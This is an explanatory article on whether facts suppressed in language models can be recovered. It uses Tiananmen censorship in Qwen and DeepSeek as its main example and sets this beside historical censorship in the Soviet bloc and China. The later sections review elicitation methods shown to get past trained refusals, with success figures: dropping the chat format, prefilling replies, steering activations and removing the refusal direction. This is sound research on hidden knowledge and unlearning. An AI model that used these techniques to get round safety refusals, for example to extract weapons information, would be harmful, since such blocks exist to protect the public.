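# Whether facts suppressed in training remain recoverable from language models

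## What it means to suppress a fact in a language model

A language model is a program that learns to predict text from a large collection of writing and can then answer questions in ordinary prose. A suppressed fact is a true statement that someone has tried to keep a model from learning or saying. Governments suppress facts for political reasons, and developers do it mostly to keep dangerous technical knowledge, private data or copyrighted text out of the answers. The methods act on different parts of the system, and some leave the fact in the model, so a persistent user may still get it out.

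On 4 June 1989, the Chinese government used soldiers and tanks to put down protests by demonstrators who wanted political reform and had gathered in and around Tiananmen Square in central Beijing (Euronews, *Beijing slams US comments on Tiananmen Square crackdown as 'smear' of China*, 2026). Many Chinese models will not give this account. According to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*, Qwen, a free model from the Chinese company Alibaba with over 3 billion downloads, "has no memory of Tiananmen Square". This claim about what the model contains is based on its answers. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, found that models of the Qwen3 generation often give false answers on censored subjects like this one but occasionally give correct ones, which would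 be odd if they had no memory of the event.

### Four places to block the answer

The earliest way to suppress a fact is data filtering, which means deleting documents or words on a topic before pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. In pretraining, the model processes a huge corpus and at each step assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to give the token that actually came next a higher probability. If every account of the Tiananmen Square massacre is removed, no text trains the model to continue "on 4 June 1989" with troops and tanks. Removing every account is hard because the event appears in biographies and travel guides as well as histories.

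A developer can instead leave the corpus alone and suppress the fact in post-training, the later training that shapes how a model answers, including what it refuses. Developers give the model sample answers to imitate, or score its own answers and reinforce the high-scoring ones. If the sample answers to questions about 1989 are all refusals, the model becomes likely to refuse those questions. If they all follow an approved narrative, the model learns to give steered answers, which are fluent replies that keep to that narrative.

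DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model (anyone can download, run and alter its files), produces both kinds. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied a downloaded copy outside the company's app. When asked about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, R1 replied that it could not answer, and it skipped the written reasoning that normally precedes its replies. At least part of the block is therefore in the weights.

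Unlearning comes later still, when the developer changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned the material. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), sorts the methods by what their designers intend. Some designers try to remove the material, most simply by running training in reverse on the unwanted passages so that their probability falls. Others accept that the model may still encode the material and only restrict what it says, for instance by training it to reply that it doesn't know.

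The last place a fact can be suppressed is outside the model. A company that runs a model as a service can put a separate program between the model and the user to check questions and answers. If the program works slowly, the user may see part of an answer before it is removed, as Futurism's *I'm Sorry Dave* describes. Reddit users asked the DeepSeek app about the famous picture of a man with grocery bags in front of tanks. The app began to produce text about the photograph, but moments later an error message replaced it. AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026) still found this behaviour in November 2026, when it put questions about feminism in China to nine models and twice saw text appear on the screen and then disappear.

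A service filter of this kind doesn't change the weights, so anyone who downloads the model runs it without the filter. But a vanishing answer is weaker evidence about the model than it looks. In one AIthropology Lab test, DeepSeek ran a web search and opened five pages before writing, so its text could have come from those pages rather than from training. Lin (2026) also points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that R1 has blocks in both the app and the weights. If outsiders can't download a model, they have no good way to tell which block they have run into.

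### How a model comes to hold a fact

Language models learn facts as a by-product of learning to predict text that states them. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) studied this process in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They resumed pretraining on partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model whose training text is public. They added passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, which the model could not have seen before, to the normal stream of documents. After every training step, they measured the probability the model gave to the correct ending of each test sentence.

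Each time a passage appeared in training, the probability the model assigned to the fact jumped, then fell as training moved on to other text. In one version of the experiment, the model was trained on the same passage ten times, a hundred steps apart, and the small gains accumulated faster than the model forgot them. Identical copies produced larger gains than paraphrases, but those gains faded faster, and both methods ended at a similar level. With paraphrases, the model did almost as well on reworded test sentences as on the original ones.

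A model should learn a fact well if many people have stated it in many different ways, and surveys of trained models support this. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared six stages of OLMo's training and found that how often a fact appears in the corpus strongly predicts whether the model can recall it. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested 38 models on more than 8,900 scholarly references. Recall rose along an S-shaped curve with the size of the model and how well the training data covered the topic. Across 16 models from four families, those two variables explained 60% of the variation. Even a poor data filter therefore has some value, because fewer mentions of a fact make for weaker recall, but a filter that is good enough for a small model may not be good enough for a large one.

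*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes facts as distributed over many weights and entangled with one another, so trying to remove one may damage others. A model has no separate entry for Tiananmen that could be deleted, because the weights that help produce a sentence about tanks in Beijing in 1989 also help produce sentences about Beijing, tanks and 1989.

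### Failing to say is not failing to know

Language models often fail to state facts they hold, even when nobody has tried to suppress them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counts a fact as *encoded* if the model usually gives the right answer when shown the original passage up to just before the answer. It counts a fact as *known* if the model usually gets each of four questions right, two that ask for the answer in different wordings and two that give the answer and ask for the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without first writing out some reasoning. With reasoning, the models tested recalled 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly.

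The passage itself could give the answer away. The study used answers that are hard to guess from the context, which reduces this problem but does not entirely remove it.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) studied three smaller open-weight models. For each of about 1,700 questions, the researchers drew 1,000 answers from the model. They also trained a simple classifier to judge from the model's internal activity whether a given answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong one, even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 tries. This shows recognition, not recall, because the researchers had to give the model the true answer to get that ranking. Still, the model's internal activity separated right answers from wrong ones, which ordinary questioning on that scale would not have revealed.

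Even a wrong answer is only weak evidence that a model has lost a fact. A model's default reply is usually at or near its most probable one, and *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) shows that the correct answer can remain among the improbable ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model's own rare correct answers made them reliable, although the training included no new facts. This worked only where the model already produced the correct answer occasionally.

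If ordinary neglect can hide a fact this well, deliberate training can too. A model that refuses to answer a question about Tiananmen may contain a full account of the event or no information about it. The same is true of a model that gives a false answer. Training may have steered it toward that answer, or it may be confabulating, which means producing a confident falsehood where a fact is missing or out of reach.

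### Masking, removal and the never-trained twin

In *masking*, the weights still hold the fact, but training makes the model unlikely to state it. In *removal*, the weights hold no more information about the fact than the weights of a model that never saw it. Post-training rewrites the same weights that carry the model's knowledge, so Lin warns against picturing masking as a separate layer that can be lifted off. A filter on the running service is neither masking nor removal, because it does not change the model.

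The definition of removal needs a comparison, and the natural one is with a second model that has the same design and the same training, minus the material in question. Silence about the fact would be the wrong standard, because a model that never read about the massacre might still guess that a government put down a protest by force. Ren and colleagues include the second model in their formal statement of the problem. If p* is the distribution of that model's answers, unlearning means finding a model whose own distribution, p_u, makes the distance D(p_u, p*) as small as possible.

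That formula compares only answers, and matching answers are not enough to show that a fact is gone. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a twin on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the twin's outputs on both languages until the two were nearly indistinguishable. Judged by its behaviour, the bilingual model had lost its Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean text for 500 more steps, it relearned the language much faster than the twin learned it. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the twin, so the bilingual model's advantage came from something left in its old weights, not from the copying. A language is much bigger than a fact about 1989, but the researchers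 found the same effect with multiplication and division.

The better test therefore compares effort. Let E be the least effort it takes to make a model state the fact, whether one counts prompts, sampled answers or steps of further training. Then:

- if E(suppressed model) ≈ E(twin), the fact was removed;
- if E(suppressed model) < E(twin), something remained.

The two models must be tested with the same methods, and "approximately equal" needs a margin, because even two twins will differ if they start from different random weights. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained ten twins and used the spread between them as the margin. Their models were image classifiers, and the aim was to make them forget a whole category of pictures. One unlearning method reduced accuracy on that category to zero, the same as a twin's. But on a scale of internal similarity where 1 means identical,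 the twins scored about 0.80 against each other, while the unlearned model scored only 0.52 against them.

They also draw a firm conclusion only when a model falls outside the range of the twins, which seems right. Such a model has kept some trace of the material, or at least differs from what retraining would have produced. A model inside the range has passed these tests but might fail others. The same applies to measures of effort. Finding a shortcut to the fact proves that something remained, but failing to find one is weaker evidence that nothing did.

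Building a twin for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would mean paying for pretraining again, which Shankar and colleagues consider infeasible for large models. Twins are therefore mostly a tool for small experiments, and claims about large commercial models have to rest on less direct evidence.

### What counts as recovery

*Recovery* means getting a model to output a suppressed fact without supplying that fact in the prompt or in further training. *Elicitation* is any change to the prompt, sampling, internal activity or weights that is meant to bring out information already stored in the model. People also use "recovery" for two other things that can produce the same output.

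A model can state a fact it never stored by inferring it from other facts. Suppose its training text contained nothing on the Tiananmen killings but did mention that Beijing came under martial law in May 1989, that the party's general secretary lost his post and that Western countries imposed sanctions. The model might conclude that the army had used force. Calderon and colleagues keep a separate class for facts that a model fails to complete in the original passage but gets right after reasoning, though they note that some of these may be stored facts that their test missed. A twin helps here too, since it can draw the same conclusion from the same remaining text.

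Fine-tuning can also make a model state a suppressed fact by teaching it that fact. Lin reports that some groups have fine-tuned R1 on uncensored answers to questions it used to refuse. If those answers mention the tanks at Tiananmen Square, the model's mentioning them afterwards shows only that it can learn. To test whether a fact is still stored, Lee and colleagues gave the same training to the suppressed model and to a comparison model that had never learned the fact. Faster learning by the suppressed model indicates that it still stored the fact.

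Three views differ on whether a suppressed fact can be recovered from a language model. The first is that censorship training only masks knowledge, so the fact stays in the weights and suitable elicitation will recover it. The second is that a fact kept out of the training text never enters the weights, so no elicitation can recover it. The third is that a capable enough model can infer the missing fact from the rest of the training text.

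## How people under censorship learned what was kept from them

Social scientists have measured how well government censorship kept facts from people, mostly in the Soviet Union, East Germany and China. They face the same difficulty as anyone who questions a censored model, because a person who doesn't state a fact may know it and keep quiet, or may never have heard it.

### Silence and ignorance

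The journalist Louisa Lim showed 100 students at four Beijing universities the Tank Man photograph, in which a lone man blocks a column of tanks near Tiananmen Square on 5 June 1989. Only 15 identified it as Beijing in 1989, and 19 thought it showed a military parade, Lim reported in KLCC's *For Many Of China's Youth, June 4 May As Well Be Just Another Day* (2014). A doctoral student in marketing asked if it was South Korea, and an astronomy student suggested Kosovo.

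Some of the students who did know the picture tensed up or shied away from it. One undergraduate at Peking University called it a sensitive topic, said he didn't think he could discuss it, and left almost at a run. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for when people misrepresent their private opinions in public because honesty seems risky. This student was hiding knowledge rather than an opinion, but his motive was the same.

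The student who suggested Kosovo was probably answering sincerely. According to KLCC, Chinese schools don't teach the events of 1989 and the official media don't mention them. Just after the crackdown, the government publicly called the protests counter-revolutionary, but that propaganda has since disappeared too. The children of people who were adults in 1989 got no account at all, not even the official one their parents could disbelieve.

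Lim's figure of 15 is best read as a minimum. Some students may have recognised the photograph but said Kosovo out of fear, and others may have known about the killings without having seen this picture. Showing one photograph once can't distinguish these cases.

In East Germany, a state institute that surveyed young people tried to make it safe to answer honestly. It handed out unmarked questionnaires to whole classes and collected them in a sealed urn, so that respondents could see that nobody could trace their answers. Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, found the answers fairly critical of the regime, though they add that nobody can now determine how much respondents still falsified them.

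Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, used a neater method with Beijing students. Half of the students saw four harmless statements and reported only how many they agreed with. The other half saw the same four plus a fifth, that they completely trusted China's central government. Subtracting the first group's average from the second's gives the share who agree with the fifth statement, without revealing any one student's view. The result was that 69.7% did not completely trust the government. When Chen and Yang asked the first group directly, 68.9% said the same, so fear had hardly distorted the direct answers. The survey was confidential and asked about an opinion, and the same students might have been less open with a stranger holding a photograph. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that most people in China who give blank answers are hiding what they know.

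### Broadcasts from abroad

Foreign radio was the main way round Soviet censorship. The largest station was the Voice of America, and the most political was Radio Liberty, which the CIA set up in the early 1950s to broadcast into the Soviet Union. Eugene Parta directed Radio Liberty's audience research, and his team interviewed more than 50,000 Soviet citizens travelling abroad between 1972 and 1990. Parta (2007) estimates in *Discovering the Hidden Listener* that Western stations reached about a quarter of Soviet adults every week from 1978 on.

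Radio Liberty itself reached only 5–10% a week for most of that time. The Soviet authorities jammed the station for most of its existence, even when they let other foreign stations through (Brandt, 2019, *Underground and Over the Air*). When the jamming stopped in November 1988, weekly reach rose to 15–16%, or about 35 million people. Among educated listeners, it rose from 15% to 28% in a year, according to Parta. So jamming had kept out perhaps half of the potential audience, but the rest still listened.

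These estimates should be treated with some caution because Soviet citizens who were allowed to travel were not typical, the researchers used a computer simulation to project from them to everyone else, and the sponsor had an interest in large audiences. But when Western clients could commission surveys inside the country, they found that 30–40% of adults had heard Western radio during the Cold War, which is consistent with these estimates. Kern and Hainmueller raise a different objection, that people who chose to listen to Radio Liberty almost certainly held different political views to begin with, so those views can't be attributed to the radio. This is right about attitudes but matters less for plain facts, because a person who first hears of an accident on the radio has learned of it there whatever their politics.

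Soviet media did not mention the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear disaster for two full days and never gave a complete report. Johnson reports in *Communicating with the World of Islam* that over a third of the Soviet citizens in one survey first learned of it from Western radio.

Listeners also told others what they heard. In 1978, 26% of urban adults considered Western radio an important source of national news, and 35% considered it an important source of international news. Its heaviest users also relied most on word of mouth, which Parta describes as an amplifier that carried the broadcasts well beyond their audience. The same data include a large group who sought no information from official media or foreign radio and learned only what others happened to tell them.

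East Germany is a better test, because access to West German television depended on geography. Most of the country received it, but the Dresden district in the south-east was too far from the transmitters. Kern and Hainmueller could therefore compare regions instead of comparing people who chose to watch with people who chose not to. They used a survey of 3,564 mostly young East Germans from the winter of 1988–89, less than a year before the Berlin Wall fell. Those with access to Western television were more satisfied with life in East Germany and more supportive of the regime. Kern and Hainmueller argue that people watched mainly for entertainment, and that this escape made life under the regime easier to bear.

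Kern later argued that West German television did not help spur the 1989 protests either, according to The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011). Meyen and Scheu also set out to debunk myths about its influence on German reunification in *The role of external broadcasting in a closed political system*.

People may still have learned the facts. Hartmann's dissertation, which uses the same differences in reception, finds that East Germans who could watch Western reports on pollution grew more concerned about it, and that access also affected how likely they were to join environmental groups. People can learn a fact without changing their opinion of the government that hid it, so support for a regime is a poor measure of what its citizens knew.

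### Typescripts that came back by radio

Facts about the Soviet Union itself often came from people inside the country who wrote down what they had seen. In *samizdat*, Russian for self-publishing, people typed banned texts and passed them on to readers who typed them again. A text circulated in a few dozen to a few hundred copies and reached several thousand readers at most, according to a history of the Western radio stations quoted in the blog post *Where it gets relevant* (2011). If a foreign station read the same text on air, it could reach millions.

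Dissidents got a great deal of samizdat out to the West, and Western stations broadcast it back. Brandt compares samizdat to the content that users now supply to media companies, since it gave Radio Liberty a nearly endless stock of programmes at little cost. In 1979 two dissidents wrote an open letter calling Radio Liberty "our national, domestic station". In *Freedom Over the Airwaves*, Semelin (2017) describes the same exchange in Czechoslovakia and Poland, where the opposition groups Charter 77 and Solidarity fed information to Western broadcasters. The Soviet dissident Vladimir Bukovsky followed the broadcasts even from a prison camp, on a home-made receiver disguised as physics equipment.

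Members of the ruling parties also listened to Western radio. In the foreword to Semelin's book, Adam Roberts recalls that when he visited Poland in 1971, a member of the ruling party's Central Committee confided that all his colleagues listened to Radio Free Europe's news every day. Parta found that Soviet Communist Party members listened to Western radio about as much as everyone else but were much less likely to discuss it with others. An observer who judged by their conversation would have underestimated how much they knew.

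### What people worked out for themselves

Some people realized they were being misled without hearing any broadcast. In The Nation's *Propaganda's Worst Enemy*, a Russian journalist who was 14 in 1986 recalls that state television described Soviet soldiers in Afghanistan as planting flower beds, while the bodies of young men who had died there arrived in the journalist's hometown every week. The journalist writes that they knew, like most Soviet children, that the soldiers must be doing something else.

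This is one person's memory, written down decades later, but it shows what people could and could not infer from such evidence. Anyone who saw the coffins could tell that the official story was false, but could not learn from them where the fighting was, how it was going or what the army was doing to Afghans. To find out, the 14-year-old was translating a report in a copy of *Time* that their father had brought home from Finland when he took away both the magazine and the notebook. He said that if anyone saw the article, the school could expel his child and the state could jail him.

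A contradiction is also much easier to notice than a gap. Chen and Yang cite experiments by the economist Benjamin Enke in which people formed biased beliefs because they overlooked what was missing from the information they saw. The students in their own study fit this pattern. More than 99% knew that China censors the internet, yet most thought foreign news would add little to what they already read.

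### Sudden blocks

Censorship can also push people toward the facts it is meant to hide. At the end of September 2014, during mass protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram, which had been accessible and very popular. To reach it, users now needed a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through a computer abroad. ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram* reported that by 30 September four of the 50 most popular free apps in China were VPNs, and that at one point members of a Chinese forum were posting several new VPN tutorials every minute. One VPN app rose overnight from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in the country to the sixth.

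Slightly more than half of the people who had been posting to Instagram from mainland China kept posting after the government blocked it. The VPNs they used to reach Instagram also let them open everything else the government had blocked, and Chen and Yang note that many did so for the first time. New Twitter users mostly followed entertainers and athletes. But in the days after the block, views also jumped for Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that China blocked, including pages on the 1989 crackdown. The page counts cover readers worldwide, so they don't identify who was reading, though the timing matches the block.

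Habit explains this better than defiance does, since people went to some trouble to recover something they used every day. Chen and Yang saw the same on a smaller scale when some students in their experiment noticed in April 2016 that China had blocked *The Economist*, and then spent much more time reading it. Habit doesn't lead people to look for a fact that was never available, because they don't miss it.

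### Giving students the open internet

Chen and Yang tested what happens when people are given free access to blocked websites. In November 2015 they recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two Beijing universities, one of them ranked at the top nationally. They set aside 331 who already had ways around the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites, and divided the rest at random. Two-thirds received 18 months' free use of a fast, reliable tool that gave access to the whole internet, normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up. In a separate random draw, the researchers chose two-thirds of the students to receive four months of encouragement to read foreign news.

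Only 55% of the students who got the tool without encouragement ever activated it. Chen and Yang also gave 100 students a free subscription to a Chinese video service in the same way, and 86% activated it within a week, so the students who never activated the tool had not just overlooked the message. Even students who used the tool regularly spent almost no time on blocked news sites.

To encourage students to use the tool, Chen and Yang first sent them newsletters for two months describing which foreign news sites existed and how their coverage differed from China's. This changed very little. They then gave students four quizzes, each with a $2.50 reward for a correct answer that could be found on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. Among students who had activated the tool, reading time on that site rose to 5.6 minutes a week, and the increase persisted for the year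 after the payments ended. At the close of the experiment, 23% of the encouraged students paid to keep their access. Chen and Yang conclude that students had underrated what they would find, and that fear had not been the main obstacle, because $2.50 would hardly have overcome it. "We need to tell people where to look," Yang said in the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019).

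Students who received both access and encouragement got 0.9 more answers right than the others on seven questions about recent events that Chinese media had censored, but did no better on events that Chinese media had covered. They were also 42% more likely to have heard of protests in Greater China over the previous decade, such as Hong Kong's Umbrella Movement of 2014. They began reading more Wikipedia, and Chen and Yang suspect that current news had prompted them to look for older events that might have been kept from them. To catch students who were only pretending to know, Chen and Yang asked about a "Tomorrow Revolution" they had invented, and almost nobody claimed to have heard of it.

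The students' beliefs also changed. Their trust in the central government fell by 21%, and they were more likely to plan on leaving China for graduate school, though no more likely to protest. Their forecast for China's economic growth in 2017 dropped by 0.9 percentage points, to 5.9%. But the better-informed students did not always make better forecasts. They expected the Shanghai stock index to end 2017 at about 3,046, while the other students expected roughly 3,360. The index closed at 3,307.

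The students' knowledge spread only modestly to others. If a student actively read foreign news and knew about a sensitive event, a roommate was on average 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. The effect was largest for the Panama Papers, the 2016 leak of records on offshore companies. Among students with no access and no treated roommate, 56% answered that question correctly, and having one treated roommate raised this to 78%.

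Chen and Yang suggest several reasons. Uninformed students don't know what to ask about or when, so informed students have to bring up censored news themselves, and talking about it looks riskier than reading it. Informed students also tend to assume that everyone else already knows. And because the platforms delete sensitive messages, the news mostly has to spread by word of mouth. Moreover, three-quarters of the students who had found their own way round the firewall before the experiment lived with another such student, so much of their talk was with people who could already look things up.

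Chen and Yang then simulated the whole student population on the Panama Papers question. Free access for everyone would raise the share of correct answers by only 3 percentage points. Access plus encouragement would raise it by another 30 points, to 98%, with about half the gain coming from roommates. The simulation assumes that the government wouldn't react, which Chen and Yang acknowledge is generous. The published paper, Chen and Yang (2019), keeps the main conclusion that China's censorship could survive even if many people got access to the open internet, because few would use it to read the news and they would tell too few others.

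### Why a government might leave holes

If so few people go looking, a government may not need to block every way around its censorship. Chen and Yang point out that incomplete blocking avoids hurting businesses that depend on the global internet and irritating the minority who insist on foreign news. Heo and Zerbini (2026) go further in *Segment and Rule*, arguing that a porous firewall can win a regime more obedience than a strict one.

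In the simplest example, the regime is equally likely to deserve obedience or not. Obeying is worth 1 to a citizen if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Disobeying is worth θ, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for people who dislike the regime more. A citizen who knows nothing else expects obedience to be worth 0.5, and so obeys if θ is below 0.5. Anyone who pays the cost of getting past the firewall can learn from an independent news outlet whether the regime deserves obedience. The regime sets that cost.

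If citizens are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average share who obey comes out as follows.

| Firewall | Who reads independent news | Average share who obey |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible to cross | Nobody | 50% |
| None | Everybody | 50% (all or none, depending on the news) |
| Cheap to cross | Opponents only | 75% |

In the last case, supporters don't cross, so they always obey. Opponents do cross, and they also obey when the news favours the regime, because they trust the source. Even a hostile American newspaper can carry favourable news, since its coverage of American gun deaths can make China look better by comparison.

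The result depends on opponents valuing foreign content more than supporters do. Information alone is worth most to undecided people, and if many of them cross the firewall, the scheme fails and full censorship works better. Heo and Zerbini cite some evidence for the sorting they need, including that the students in Chen and Yang's study who already used VPNs trusted the government less than the others did. This shows that leaks can work this way, but not that any government planned them to. The simpler explanation, that businesses need the open internet, probably accounts for much of the leakage.

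### From populations to models

The Peking University student who knew the photograph and fled resembles a masked model. The student who guessed Kosovo is closer to a model with the fact removed, specifically by data filtering, since nobody had to erase anything. The guess resembles confabulation. The never-trained twin has a rough human counterpart in Dresden, where people grew up with the same government and schools as other East Germans but without the broadcasts.

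In most of these cases, however, people got the fact from outside, through Radio Liberty, West German television, a smuggled typescript or a VPN. The equivalent for a model is getting the fact from the prompt or a web search, which is not recovery. Only two kinds of case bear on what a model still holds after suppression. In the first, people already knew the fact and said so when conditions changed, as with the unmarked questionnaires and the sealed urn. In the second, people worked out part of the truth from what the censor overlooked, as the 14-year-old did with the coffins. A capable model might do the same with scattered hints in its training text.

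People under censorship differ greatly from language models because they choose what they read. The students in Beijing had the open internet for 18 months but mostly ignored its news, and that lack of interest does much to help Chinese censors keep information from people. A model trains on every article in its data, including those no student would have clicked on, so a developer who wants to keep a fact out of the model can't rely on lack of interest.

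People who keep quiet out of fear can start talking when the danger passes, or when they are alone with someone they trust. A refusal that comes from post-training does not depend on such changes in circumstances. If the Chinese government lifted its ban on discussing 1989, every downloaded copy of a model that refuses to discuss it would keep refusing until someone changed the prompt or the weights. The model's weights also stop changing when training ends, so later evidence, such as the arrival of coffins or a roommate's mention of the Panama Papers, does not change what it learned.

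Whether an imperfect block is good enough also depends on its purpose. A government that wants most citizens to remain uninterested in the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown can tolerate a few million finding out about it. A developer who suppresses instructions for making a weapon can't tolerate even a few people getting past the block, because the people determined enough to do so are the ones it was meant to stop.

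Open-weight models do have one advantage over human subjects, which is that researchers can run every test on a fresh, identical copy. Once Lim had shown a student the photograph, having seen it could affect how that student responded in a second test.

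## The view that censorship training only masks knowledge

On the masking view, a censored model learned about the killings of 1989 in pretraining, and post-training then taught it when not to mention them. This view applies the superficial alignment hypothesis, a broader idea about post-training that Zhou and colleagues named in 2023. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes the hypothesis as the claim that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge and post-training adds little beyond a way of answering.

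This idea is somewhat more plausible for censorship training, because such training doesn't reward forgetting. If a developer reinforces refusals to questions about Tiananmen, a refusal earns the same reward whether or not the model's weights still encode the facts.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) replaces the vague word "superficial" with a measurement, the length of the shortest program that brings a model up to a given standard on a task. For a model fresh from pretraining, that program may be megabytes or even gigabytes long. After post-training, less than a kilobyte is enough. Post-training therefore shortens the program needed to reach existing abilities, and censorship would lengthen it for selected facts.

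### The wrapper

The best-known illustration of this view comes from *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which studied very small models whose abilities the researchers had chosen. One model had learned to count letters in a string, nearly always the letter a. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count b's, using strings that usually contained exactly one more b than a. The model could therefore usually get the right answer by counting the a's as before and adding one.

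After this training the model did badly at counting a. But when the researchers deleted between 5 and 15 of its neurons (single units of the network), its counting of a improved and its counting of b got worse. Jain and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had left the old ability in place and added a small "wrapper" around it. But with a higher learning rate, which moves the weights further at each step, fine-tuning sometimes damaged the old ability itself.

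They also ran a test on models that write simple children's stories, using as a control a model whose pretraining stories had contained no plot twists. They fine-tuned six versions of a model to stop writing twists, then trained all six and the control to write them. After 30 steps of this training, the six models wrote twists in 44% to 88% of their stories, and the control in 31%. The control had caught up by 3,000 steps. Two of the six had started at 12%, the same rate as the control, so their stories could not be told apart from the control's by twist rate until the retraining began.

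This is good evidence of masking by the standard of effort, but only for small models and for the skill of writing a twist, which doesn't require a model to have stored any particular fact.

### How deep the changes go

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared how versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B from before and after post-training represent facts. They gave a model a false statement, such as that Seattle is in France, and replaced its internal activity at one point with activity recorded during a true statement. If the model's verdict changed from false to true, that point helped represent the fact. They repeated this for every layer and word to map where the model represented the fact. In the Llama models, the maps from before and after post-training had correlations of about 0.98 or higher.

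Du and colleagues also copied activity between the two versions. Activity from the earlier version almost always worked in the later one, but the reverse often failed, so post-training had kept the old way of representing facts and added new ones. The direction in the model's activity that separates true statements from false ones hardly changed, while the refusal direction changed more. The masking view predicts these results, but nobody had trained these models to deny facts such as Seattle being in the United States. The study shows that ordinary post-training leaves facts where they were, but censorship training might disrupt them more.

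Laubrock's results are hard to reconcile with the view that training adds only a thin outer layer over a model's knowledge. He compared what a simple classifier could read from a model's internal activity with what the model answered. In one task, which was to judge whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, the classifier could tell them apart, but the models mostly could not when asked, and post-training made their answers worse on average. In the two models for which developers had released a copy from each stage of training, the weights responsible for the change were in the early layers. Post-training can also improve answers. Several models answered badly about statements containing "not" until post-training corrected them, although their internal activity had separated true from false all along.

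When Laubrock added just 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to the fine-tuning data, the model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but became systematically wrong on chat messages. So a model can hold information and have learned to use it badly, which is close to the masking view of censorship. But it doesn't follow that anyone can remove the censorship and recover the original model.

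### Ninety questions for censored models

Casademunt and colleagues tested models that companies had censored. They had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 subjects, including Tiananmen, Falun Gong, Tibet, COVID and Xi Jinping. Qwen3-32B answered each of the 960 questions five times, and another model scored the answers for accuracy. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest scores, using 10 to tune their methods and 90 for the test.

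To list what a good answer would contain, the researchers then had GPT-4.1 mini, an American model that answers such questions freely, reply to each question 20 times. They extracted the facts, dropped any that appeared in fewer than three replies, and had a Google model check the rest, which left more than 1,500 reference facts. For a question about why the dissident Liu Xiaobo was detained in 2008, the facts include that he helped write Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic freedoms, and that Czechoslovakia's Charter 77 inspired the manifesto.

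The main tests used Qwen3-32B and a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Each model answered every question ten times. The researchers first scored each answer separately, as a user would see it, recording the share of reference facts it stated, whether it contradicted any, and an overall honesty score from 0 to 100. They then pooled the ten answers, as an interrogator might. A fact counted as stated if the model gave it correctly more often than it contradicted it, and as contradicted if the reverse was true. The remaining facts never came up.

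Pooling answers recovers many more facts, even with no special technique. A single answer from Qwen3-32B contained 44.9% of the facts on average, and ten together contained 68.8%. For the smaller model, the figures were 14.1% and 26.5%. Much of the censorship therefore only makes a fact less likely to appear in any one answer, and asking repeatedly gets past part of it.

Qwen3-32B's honesty score barely changed when it reasoned in writing before answering, going from 42.8 to 42.1. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helps models recall many facts they otherwise miss. If these models merely had trouble remembering, reasoning should have helped here too.

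### What the researchers changed

The simplest technique was a standing instruction to be truthful. In another, the researchers began the model's reply by restating the question as the start of a sentence, and the model continued from there. They also had the model write the user's next message instead of its own.

Another technique dropped the chat format. Post-training uses conversations with special markers around each speaker's turn, and a model may learn to censor its answers only when those markers are present. The researchers left the markers out and put the question in an ordinary passage for the model to continue, as it did in pretraining. The passage mentioned a censored reply and ended where an unbiased one would begin.

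For examples in context, they put 16 questions about common misconceptions before the real question, each with a correct answer the same model had given earlier. For honesty fine-tuning, they trained the models on conversations in which a user asks whether the previous reply was honest and gets a frank assessment. These conversations covered topics such as English exams and were unrelated to Chinese politics.

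Activation steering alters a model's internal activity while leaving the prompt and weights unchanged. The researchers recorded this activity under instructions to be accurate and under instructions to be inaccurate, then added the average difference to the model's activity as it answered. They also tested copies of the model from which others had already deleted the refusal direction.

The table gives the percentage of reference facts that each model stated or contradicted over ten answers.

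| Technique | Qwen3-32B, stated | Qwen3-32B, contradicted | Qwen3-VL-8B, stated | Qwen3-VL-8B, contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 22.2 | 26.5 | 43.8 |
| Instruction to be truthful | 76.1 | 19.6 | 26.9 | 42.0 |
| Start of reply supplied | 77.4 | 14.7 | 36.7 | 36.2 |
| Model writes the user's message | 53.6 | 21.0 | 18.4 | 20.7 |
| No chat format | 85.1 | 7.5 | 60.9 | 22.1 |
| Examples in context | 85.9 | 8.3 | 49.7 | 37.9 |
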